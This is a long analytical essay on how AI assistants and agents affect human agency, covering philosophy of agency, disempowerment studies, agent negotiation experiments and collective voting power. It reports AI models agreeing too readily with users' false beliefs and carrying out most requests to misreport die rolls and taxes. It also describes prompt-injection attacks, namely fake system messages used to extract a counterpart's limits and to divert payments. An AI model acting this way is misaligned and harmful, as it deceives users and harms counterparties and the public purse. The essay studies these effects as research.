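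The test of understanding, which gets its main support from Anscombe, is whether people can grasp why a decision came out as it did. They do not need a technical description of the system. The tenant needs to know that the council's model counted a month of overtime as regular pay, because she can dispute that reason without knowing how the model stores numbers.

Authorship means that people's ends are their own, as Frankfurt and Bratman require. It is the hardest test to apply, since everyone gets wishes from others, including parents, friends and advertisers. The philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether a person would disown a desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. A woman who learns that she likes gardening because her grandfather did will probably be pleased. She may feel differently about liking a brand if she learns that a company tested 50 messages on her to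 make her like it.

Reversal means that people can take a decision back. Pettit's account supports it most directly, because somebody who can dismiss a decision-maker is not at its mercy. Bratman's planners also need to be able to revise their plans. People cannot undo some decisions, such as surgery, but they can still withdraw the authority to make the next one. Reversal can also be slow, as with Andrea's 24 hours, provided the people concerned chose the delay.

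### Four imaginary cases

A kindly slave master may hardly ever interfere with the people he owns. They have some influence, since on most days their lives go roughly as they wish. They may also understand him very well. A slave who learns to read the master's moods can avoid more and more interference, and would be growing freer if freedom were only the absence of interference. Their hopes may be entirely their own. But they cannot leave, and they cannot stop him if he decides to sell one of them. They can therefore have influence, understanding and authorship for years without ever having the power of reversal. Joseph Priestley described the lightly governed American colonies in similar terms, writing that if the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, they could also make them pay their last.

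A ward might be content because her guardian grants her every wish. Her influence could hardly be greater, but her agency also depends on where her wishes came from. If the guardian raised her to want only what suits him, they are not really her own. He would let her leave if she asked, but he has made sure she never will, so being able to reverse the arrangement does little for her agency. If the wishes are her own and he would let her go, it is hard to say what she lacks apart from practice in looking after herself. She is content in both cases, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an AI system by how satisfied its users are.

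Critics of Pettit also point out that children depend on their parents' largely unchecked power, and few people think it would be better if they didn't. This is a fair point, but it shows only that such power can be worth accepting for people who can't yet run their own lives, and a good parent tries to make it unnecessary.

Frankfurt's most famous example, from 1969, separates authorship from influence. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for his action although he could not have done anything else. Jones is the author of the action and can explain why he did it. But he has no influence over the outcome, which would have been the same if he had wanted something different, and he has no chance of reversing it. An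 office could create a similar situation by letting caseworkers decide on benefits while a model overrules any figure that differs from its own. A caseworker whose figures always happened to match the model's might never learn that it could overrule them.

Finally, a system would pass the test of influence perfectly if it always did what a person would have chosen, before she had thought about it. Sen discussed a similar case, in which a doctor gives an unconscious accident victim the treatment the patient would have chosen. He thought that this serves the patient's freedom even though the patient controls nothing.

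That seems right for somebody who is unconscious, but less so for somebody who is awake. People often find out what they want by choosing, so there may be no fact about which job a woman would accept until she has weighed the offers. A system that works from her past choices may also hold her to preferences she no longer has. And she would learn from a notification what the system had done for her, much as she learns what other people have done, so Anscombe would not count it as her own action. Her understanding and authorship are both in doubt, even though she never gets a result she would have refused.

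Because the tests can disagree, saying that a system preserves human agency means little without specifying which kind. A company can truthfully report that its software follows users' wishes even if those users can't find out what it did or stop it.

### What the tenant lost

The tenant had influence over her rent, because she set a limit of 1,100 and a different limit could have produced a different deal. She also wanted to stay, and that wish was her own. The clause about minor repairs is more like the burglar case. She intentionally arranged for her agent to sign a lease, but she did not intentionally take on the repairs. If she asks the agent why it accepted the clause, it will give an explanation, but a language model's account of its own steps can differ from what actually produced them. Her agency is weakest in reversing the deal. She can cancel the app tomorrow, but the lease binds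 her for two years. A human letting agent might have accepted the same terms, but he would probably have phoned her first.

The benefit decision was never the tenant's alone, because other people pay for the benefit. In this case, influence and authorship belong to the council's voters, through the councillors they elect. Voters have little of either if the model's designers decided how to treat overtime, much as the Dutch grant office's designers decided how to read the rules on travel expenses. The tenant's personal claim is to understanding and reversal, and she will find it difficult to get the decision reversed if she doesn't understand it.

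In the zoning vote, the residents as a group influenced which of the three options won. Their authorship is in doubt because a city system drafted the options. Voters can change the zoning rules later, but construction may be finished by then.

### Does it matter if people are better off?

There is a serious case for not worrying about this. The tenant pays 110 a month less than the 1,200 the landlord first asked. Bargaining alone against a company with several thousand flats, she might have paid the full amount, so it seems odd to complain that software took away a capacity she barely had. People already leave decisions to surgeons and pilots without feeling diminished. If agency is valuable only because it helps people get what they need, they should be glad to hand it over to a system that meets those needs better.

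One reply is that acting for oneself is part of a good life, not just a means to one. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected many to refuse, because they want to write a novel or make a friend, not just feel as if they had. This is a good argument for keeping agency in friendship, work or raising children, but a weaker one for keeping it in negotiating a lease, which few people value for its own sake.

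Agency also protects people against mistakes. John Stuart Mill argued that a person usually knows her own circumstances better, and cares more about her own well-being, than anyone who decides for her. The tenant knew that her overtime had lasted a month, information the council's model lacked. Chai and Railton describe action as a kind of experiment, because unexpected results show us where our picture of the world is wrong. If software acts for people, they get less of this feedback, so they may learn less and become worse at noticing mistakes.

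Better systems would make fewer mistakes, which weakens this reply. Chai and Railton themselves give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. But winning at chess is clearly defined, unlike a good life for a tenant. If a system pursued the wrong goal very competently, somebody would need to notice and object.

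Another reply concerns self-respect. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined Nowheresville, a place where people are kind and generous but nobody has rights. Residents may receive many good things, but they can never claim anything as their due. Feinberg thought they would lack something essential to self-respect, the ability to see themselves as people who can make claims on others. A tenant who receives a generous benefit from a system she cannot challenge would be in much the same position.

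A sceptic could rightly answer that self-respect adapts when people stop doing a task themselves, since most people cannot grow their own food and feel no shame about it. But Feinberg was writing about people's standing towards one another. The tenant can keep her standing while a machine does all the arithmetic, provided that she can make a claim and somebody has to answer it. None of these replies shows that people should do everything themselves. They most strongly support keeping the ability to object and to take decisions back, which people can do while delegating a great deal.

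### Measuring agency in conversations with AI

The largest attempt to measure these losses, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain gave Anthropic as their affiliation, so the company's own researchers led the study.

Some researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is somebody deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Losing a skill or deferring to someone does not in itself count as disempowerment. A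 sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. This definition mostly concerns whether a person understands her situation and whether her judgements and actions are her own. It leaves out whether the world responds to what she wants, and the slower loss of influence across whole societies that other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group.

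Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for distorted values and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

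The assistant misled people mostly by agreeing with them too readily, for instance by confirming a user's suspicion that relatives or government agencies were persecuting him, and seldom by inventing facts. In cases involving actions, the assistant most often wrote complete messages, many of them to a partner or family member, which the user apparently sent unchanged. Some users came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%.

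The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was lower when users had acted against their values, which they often regretted. The users with false beliefs resemble the contented ward, since they were happy with an exchange that had left them worse informed. Training a model to maximise approval might therefore encourage such exchanges. However, when the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, its scores did not encourage or discourage disempowering answers much.

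In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in the assistant may have contributed, but the study cannot separate these explanations.

The exact rates also deserve some caution. The researchers report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person rated mild and the model rated moderate would count as agreement. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again. Sharma and colleagues therefore think they undercounted actual disempowerment.

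*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment. It tests AI assistants for six behaviours that should support this capacity, but does not study real users. One language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored the assistants' answers by deducting points from ten. The table gives the average score across 25 models, with 100% meaning full support.

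| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a long paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and intends to follow it | 39.2% |
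| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported human agency the most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Four of the latest models scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. But Anthropic's models fell on maintaining social boundaries, from around 90% in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the Claude 4 generation. Sturgeon and colleagues first evaluated 20 models and later added five, but the newest date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

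The behaviours themselves are open to dispute. An adult who wants a companion, or a straight answer about whether to quit her job, might say that an assistant overrides her agency by refusing. People also disagree about individual answers. When 468 people rated a sample of 900 answers, the typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scoring model's agreement was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn developers against maximising the scores.

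Each test also consists of a single message and reply, and Sharma and colleagues studied one person talking to one assistant. Neither method would examine the exchange between the tenant's agent and the landlord's software, in which the agent accepted the repair clause.

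## Acting through an AI agent

The tenant did not intentionally take on the minor repairs, but her agent agreed to them in her name. People have long acted through lawyers, brokers and trustees, and these relationships show what is required for a result to count as the principal's own.

### Lawyers, brokers and trustees

A client who hires a lawyer to settle a dispute decides what she wants, and the lawyer works out how to get it. Suppose she tells him to accept nothing below 10,000. If he gets 12,000 with an argument she would never have thought of, the result is still her doing, because she set the goal and left the means to him. If he settles for 8,000 without asking her, the result is his doing, because he went below the limit she set.

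A broker selling a house on a 2% commission may have less reason than the seller to hold out for a higher price. An extra 5,000 on the price brings the seller 4,900 and the broker 100, so he may prefer to sell quickly. The seller can allow for this if she knows how he is paid, but she can't allow for a secret payment from the buyer.

A trustee manages property for someone else, often a child, under terms set by whoever created the trust. He owes the child strict loyalty, but she cannot give him orders and usually cannot dismiss him. If he invests well, she becomes richer without having done anything. He looks after her welfare but does not act as her proxy.

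Proxy agency therefore seems to need instruction, fidelity, disclosure, loyalty and the power of recall. The principal gives an instruction that expresses her own aim. The proxy carries it out faithfully, including the parts she took for granted. He tells her what he did and what he stands to gain. He does not trade her interests for his own or somebody else's. She can dismiss him or stop him before he goes further.

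Most of these conditions serve one of the four tests. A person's instruction makes her the author of the result, fidelity gives her influence over it, disclosure lets her understand it, and recall lets her reverse course. Loyalty matters where she cannot check the agent's work. The conditions also come in degrees, and more of one can make up for less of another. For example, a client who speaks to her lawyer every day needs to trust him less than a client in hospital does.

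### What changes with software

A law firm normally cannot represent both sides of a negotiation without their informed consent. But a tenant's app and the landlord's software may well run on the same company's model, and both sides may be unaware of it. Two copies of a model can work separately without sharing information, so this need not involve disloyalty. But the company earns money from both sides, and a landlord with several thousand flats is a more valuable customer than a tenant with a cheap subscription.

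In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish agents by who supplies them. A "bring-your-own" agent carries a person's instructions from one platform to the next. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform where the deal takes place, much as a bowling alley lends its customers shoes. The platform's agent is easier to set up and may perform better there because it can use the platform's own data, but it can also steer customers towards the options the platform prefers. Platforms might also shut out other agents, leaving people no alternative.

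AI agents also do more than anyone can watch. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people want to finish bargaining because it uses up their time, whereas an agent uses only computing power. In January 2026, an agent could start negotiating a rental for summer 2027 while keeping many other negotiations going. A human broker makes a few dozen calls a week and can describe all of them. A principal whose agent has sent 3,000 messages will probably read a summary, and if the agent wrote it, she is relying on the agent to report its own mistakes.

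Finally, agents have to infer wishes that their principals never stated. Shahidi and colleagues say that people cannot spell out everything they want, and that an agent can misread what they do spell out. The risk grows with the number of things a person cares about. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer also cares about things like schools, noise, light and the commute. The tenant could easily state her limit of 1,100, but her instructions didn't cover a two-year term or a dripping tap, and she may not have had a view on either until she saw the lease.

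The agent could consult the person it acts for, and Shahidi and colleagues treat deciding when to do so as a central design problem. An agent that asks about everything saves that person no time, but one that never asks will sometimes commit them to terms they would have refused.

### Does a faithful agent enlarge human agency?

The best case for AI agents grants that many of them will be flawed and asks what a faithful one would do for people. It runs roughly as follows:

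1. A person has more agency when more outcomes depend on what she wants.
2. Many outcomes do not depend on it today, because searching, comparing and bargaining take time and skill that she lacks.
3. A faithful agent supplies the time and skill, and uses them to pursue her aims.
4. What such an agent does on her instructions counts as her own doing.
5. So a faithful agent gives her more agency.

The claim about time and skill has good support. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade, and they deal with sellers' agents who sell homes every day. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to narrow such gaps and to take on tasks that were previously not worth anyone's effort. For example, an AI agent could write to 40 landlords overnight, which a tenant might never do herself.

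However, the argument depends on her aims existing before the agent starts work, and people often find out what they want by choosing. A renter whose agent returns with a signed lease may discover only after moving in that she hates living on the ground floor. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could help people discover their preferences. For example, an assistant might notice that a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, and ask whether light and green space matter to her. This is a good reply for an assistant that shows her options and leaves the choice to her, but it doesn't answer the objection to an agent that completes the purchase.

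Inferred wishes can also be out of date. In a harmless example from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. It had inferred his taste correctly but missed that he no longer needed a snowboard. That mistake is obvious, but if an agent keeps choosing quiet jobs for someone who was shy at 22, neither of them may ever find out that she has changed.

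A person can be held to an earlier decision without losing agency. Someone who chooses to have part of her salary go into savings wants to limit what she can spend later, and Bratman would count the plan as hers. But when an AI agent infers a rule from a person's behaviour, that person has not chosen the rule and may not know it exists.

The last difficulty is that the company supplying the agent has interests of its own. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents may be free and funded by advertising, like search engines. A tenant with such an agent might see flats only from landlords who advertise. She would probably still get a decent flat, so she would have no reason to complain. Defenders can fairly reply that human brokers have interests too, and that people would leave a disloyal provider for a better one. But people can only do that if they can tell which agents are loyal.

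The argument is therefore strongest when people know what they want, can say it in a few words and can recognise whether they got it, as when they want the cheapest ticket for a particular train. It is weakest for decisions such as where to live, because much of the task is working out what they want.

### What people ask agents to do

An instruction can be vague because the principal has not thought about it, or because she would rather not say what she means. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

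In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% when people wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each roll. It fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the program, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

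Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how wrong the cheating feels. Writing "if the die shows a two, report a six" is plainly lying, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. This is plausible, but the dial itself may account for some of the drop. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the observed figure.

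The result was more reassuring when people gave instructions in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. In a further study, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines in this study, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

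The agents' behaviour differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop three of the four models in the die task. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

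These results complicate the idea of fidelity. A human proxy who refuses an improper order is less faithful to his principal, but he protects other people and sometimes gives the principal a chance to reconsider. Machines that obey more readily remove this check. They also weaken authorship, because someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the lie she wanted and can tell herself that the machine told it. At the end of the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

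Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. One possible reason is that setting an agent's strategy in advance commits people to a plan, whereas the die task mainly offers them an excuse. But people can also choose which agent to use, and in a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who saw agents' earlier reports preferred the dishonest ones. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models such choices, with the share of each type of agent depending on how many people adopt it. If agents spread this way, a provider that makes its agent honest may lose customers to one that does not.

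### Clear instructions, poor choices

Even an honest principal with precise wishes can get a poor result. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features at the lowest price, such as flautas in a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

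The researchers calculated how well each customer did as

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of what she wants. If the flautas cost 11 on average, the dinner she asked for is worth 22 to her. If she pays 11 for it, her utility is 11. If her agent finds the same dish for 9 in a restaurant without the music she required, her utility is minus 9, because fit is 0 and she still paid 9.

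When the strongest models were given the three best matches for each request, they came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and usually worse still when they saw more results. With 100 search results instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with little reasoning, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. This counts against the hope that an agent will compare every option because running it costs little.

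All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and often choosing the third in close to 0%. This does the customer no harm if the offers are equally good, but it means a business that answers quickly can beat one with a better price. Bansal and colleagues estimate the advantage of speed over quality at 10 to 30 times.

Some businesses in the simulation also tried to deceive the agents, for instance with invented awards or text disguised as a system instruction (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but GPT-4o and two smaller models could be tricked into sending all their payments to the deceptive business.

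The customers' wishes were complete and fixed, so the agents did not have to guess what anyone wanted. They also had no reason to be disloyal, so the losses came from mistakes. A real tenant's agent faces the same difficulties with vaguer instructions. However, the experiment used fairly simple agents built on 2025 models, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does today.

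### How much the instructions matter

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition to find out which instructions produce good negotiators. Participants wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a job offer and a lease. An early version of the paper reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions.

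Friendly, sympathetic agents did better overall than cold ones. One agent, told to use ruthless tactics to win, often ended up with nothing because its counterparts walked away. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents gained mainly by reaching more deals, and that they got less than colder agents from the deals they did reach. A tenant who badly wants to stay may be right to prefer a warm agent, though she will probably pay more rent.

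Another successful agent used prompt injection. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system message, which asked for three offers, from opening to "best and final", and promised that the other agent would not see the answer. MIT Sloan reports that this trick was very effective for claiming value. Used on the tenant's agent, it would reveal that she could pay 1,100. A human letting agent would be very unlikely to believe a note from the landlord that claimed to come from the tenant.

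People differ in how well they instruct AI agents. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's gender and personality explained a substantial part of the differences in how their agents fared, although the agents had no information about either. These differences were sometimes the reverse of those seen when people bargain in person. The paper calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's aims "machine fluency" and treats it as a new source of inequality. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), also warns of "specification hazard", presumably the risk that instructions fail to capture what the person giving them wants.

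People who hope an AI agent will make up for their poor haggling may therefore be disappointed. Someone who is shy about money may also be shy in the instructions she gives the agent. In one sense the agent is then more truly hers, since it bargains somewhat as she would, but she wanted it to do what she couldn't.

### When one side has a better agent

*Project Deal* is the clearest evidence so far of what happens when people's agents differ in quality. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and bargained in a chat channel for a week without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later handed over the actual goods.

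The researchers also ran three parallel markets to gather data. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees did not know about this difference.

People with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, a stronger agent got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be somewhat too high, because stronger agents may also have found better opportunities.

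The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results.

These figures are not enough to show that people did not notice. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 could easily arise by chance, but it could also arise if many of them had noticed a little. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can average out to 4. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes the models, trading with colleagues. Still, the survey showed them the results of all four markets, so they had a better chance of noticing than most customers, who would see only one result and have nothing to compare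 it with.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold or at what price, once the researchers controlled for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with the findings of Imas and colleagues. This may be partly because a request to "negotiate hard" in a ten-minute interview is minor compared with the strategies that entrants in the MIT competition spent days testing. In everyday use, people will probably tell their agents about as much as Anthropic's employees did, in which case the quality of the agent they can afford will matter more than what they tell it.

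### The tenant's lease, negotiated twice

Suppose the landlord's company would accept 1,040 a month rather than risk an empty flat. Any rent between 1,040 and the tenant's limit of 1,100 would suit both sides. Two equally good agents might settle near the middle, at 1,070. If the landlord's agent is stronger, the tenant gets the lease she actually signed, at 1,090. She then pays 480 more over two years, not counting repairs.

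She influences the rent in both cases, but in different ways. Between equal agents, her limit is only one consideration, and her agent can use others, such as the landlord's cost of finding a new tenant. If the landlord's agent is stronger, it may work out her limit from the pattern of her offers and push the rent towards it. The rent then depends very closely on what she told her agent, so if she had set her limit at 1,080, she might have paid 1,070. But it follows the most she would tolerate, even though she wanted to pay as little as possible.

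The imbalance between agents reduces the tenant's understanding most. If the agents are equal, she can ask for a record of the offers, and it may show her that the repair clause got her a lower rent. She can get the same kind of record when her agent is the weaker one, and it looks much the same, an ordinary exchange that ended below her limit. She would need to know how tenants with better agents had fared to find out that she overpaid, and Anthropic had to run four markets side by side to measure that difference.

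Making the agents equally strong corrects an unfair price but hardly changes authorship. Without instructions from her, an equally strong agent would also have had to guess what she thought about repairs.

The lease also binds her for two years in both cases. She would have a real chance to refuse it if agents could not sign until their principals had had three days to read the terms. This rule would help her more when the agents are equal, because she could then reject a clause she dislikes, whereas with unequal agents she would have no reason to reject a rent that looks like a good result.

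She could pay for a stronger agent herself, but the landlord can spread the cost of his over several thousand flats.

### A duty of loyalty

One proposed remedy is to give AI agents fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must by law put another person's interests before their own, avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and act with reasonable care. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data, and he calls these companies information fiduciaries. The case is stronger for a company whose software signs leases in its customers' names than for one that only stores their photographs. The duties would have to fall on the company, because software cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

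Such a duty would deal fairly directly with the provider's own interests. The tenant's app could not take secret payments from landlords or show her their flats first. If the app's maker also supplied the landlord's agent, the maker would have to tell her. She could also go to court more easily, because she would only need to show that the company had an undisclosed conflict of interest, not how the model reached its decision.

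The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to Balkin's proposal on the ground that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A business funded by advertisers can hardly put its users first without changing how it makes money. This objection is weaker for an agent that customers pay for. It suggests that a duty to users might have to come with a ban on some sources of income.

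Loyalty also does not make an agent good at its job. The employees represented by Haiku lost money even though their agents did their best for them. A duty of care requires only reasonable competence, which a weaker model may well have, and a lawyer does not breach that duty merely because the other side hired a better one. Loyalty also does not settle whether an agent should follow the tenant's instructions or her interests when they conflict. A trustee's duty leans towards her interests, so an agent under that duty might protect her by refusing to rent a noisy flat that she loves, even though this would go against her wishes.

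An agent's duty to its principal can also harm other people, as when it cheats on a tax return because its principal wants it to. Lawyers owe duties to the court, which is one reason they may not lie for their clients, and AI agents would need comparable limits. Köbis and colleagues found that general reminders to be honest may not be enough to enforce such limits.

Enforcement is the hardest part because people rarely complain about losses they have not noticed. A regulator could use Anthropic's method and give the same request to several companies' agents, varying who pays the provider or who is on the other side. If tenants' agents regularly got worse terms from landlords who were also the provider's customers, the comparison would reveal a pattern that no single tenant could have detected.

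## Deciding together when AI systems take part

Even if the tenant's agent is completely loyal, it can only get her things that one tenant can have on her own. It cannot get family-sized flats built in her district or make the landlord replace the boiler that heats all 60 homes in her building. For such things, she has to decide and act with other people. This collective agency depends on meetings, votes and rules of procedure. AI systems have begun to take part in collective decisions by summarising opinions, drafting options and sometimes voting.

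### How a group makes up its mind

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. A group qualifies if it has goals and acts on its views about the world to reach them. Unlike people waiting at a bus stop, a council qualifies, because it can resolve to cut traffic, find out that its scheme has failed and try another.

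Combining the views of a group's members can produce an inconsistent set of views, even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose three councillors must decide whether to build a housing estate, and all agree that they should build if the town is short of homes and the council can afford it, but not otherwise. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks the town is short of homes but the council can't afford to build. Carla thinks the council has the money but the town has enough homes. Two of the three believe there is a shortage and two believe the council can afford the estate, which together imply that the council should build, but two are against building.

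List and Pettit conclude that a group needs a procedure for dealing with such conflicts. If the councillors vote on the two reasons and accept what follows, they build the estate, though only Ana wanted it. If they vote on the estate directly, they don't build it. An AI system that writes up the panel's opinion also has to resolve the conflict, and the councillors may never learn that it existed.

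A group can also lose collective agency while its members gain individual choices. Imagine that the 60 households in the tenant's building used to bargain through a tenants' association. Now each has an agent that offers a choice of rents, lease lengths and repair clauses, so people stop going to meetings and the association dissolves. No household can get a new boiler for the building through its own lease, and the residents no longer have a way to demand one together. A survey that asked only whether they had more choice would not detect this loss, because they could truthfully say yes.

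### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure losses of this kind. Their report for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if it settles a choice whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

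Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. Any three members who agree can settle a question, and there are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those ten coalitions is all human. Six combine two people with one AI system, and three combine one person with both systems.

Each of the five members still has one vote, but if the two AI systems run the same model and always vote alike, they act as one participant with two votes. The Banzhaf index measures a participant's voting power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that participant. The AI pair is indispensable to six winning coalitions, and each of the three humans is indispensable to two. The pair therefore accounts for six of the twelve cases, or half the voting power, and each human has a sixth.

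| Committee (illustration) | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | Voting power of each human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 10 | 1/5 |
| Three humans, two AI systems voting separately | 10 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Three humans, two AI systems voting as one | 4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Three humans and no other members | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |

People vote in blocs too, and a party with two of the five seats would have the same power as the AI pair. But party members can rebel, and everybody knows which party they belong to. A committee that buys two systems from different suppliers may not know that both run on the same model. The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make.

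Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. The last row of the table shows what happens if the committee abolishes two seats because software now does those members' work. The remaining three members each have more power than before, so only a comparison with the old committee would show that two people have lost their say. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide, as in the second and third rows. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. All five members and all ten minimal coalitions could then be human, even though an AI system had chosen what they could vote for.

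### One coalition for everything

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive coalition contains a minimal one, so every decisive coalition must then include all of this one's members. Each member can therefore block any decision, and when they all agree, they can decide without anyone else's support.

This closely resembles the conclusion of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. The rule had to meet two modest conditions. If everybody prefers A to B, the group should too, and the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that, for a finite group, any rule that meets both conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always become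 the group's.

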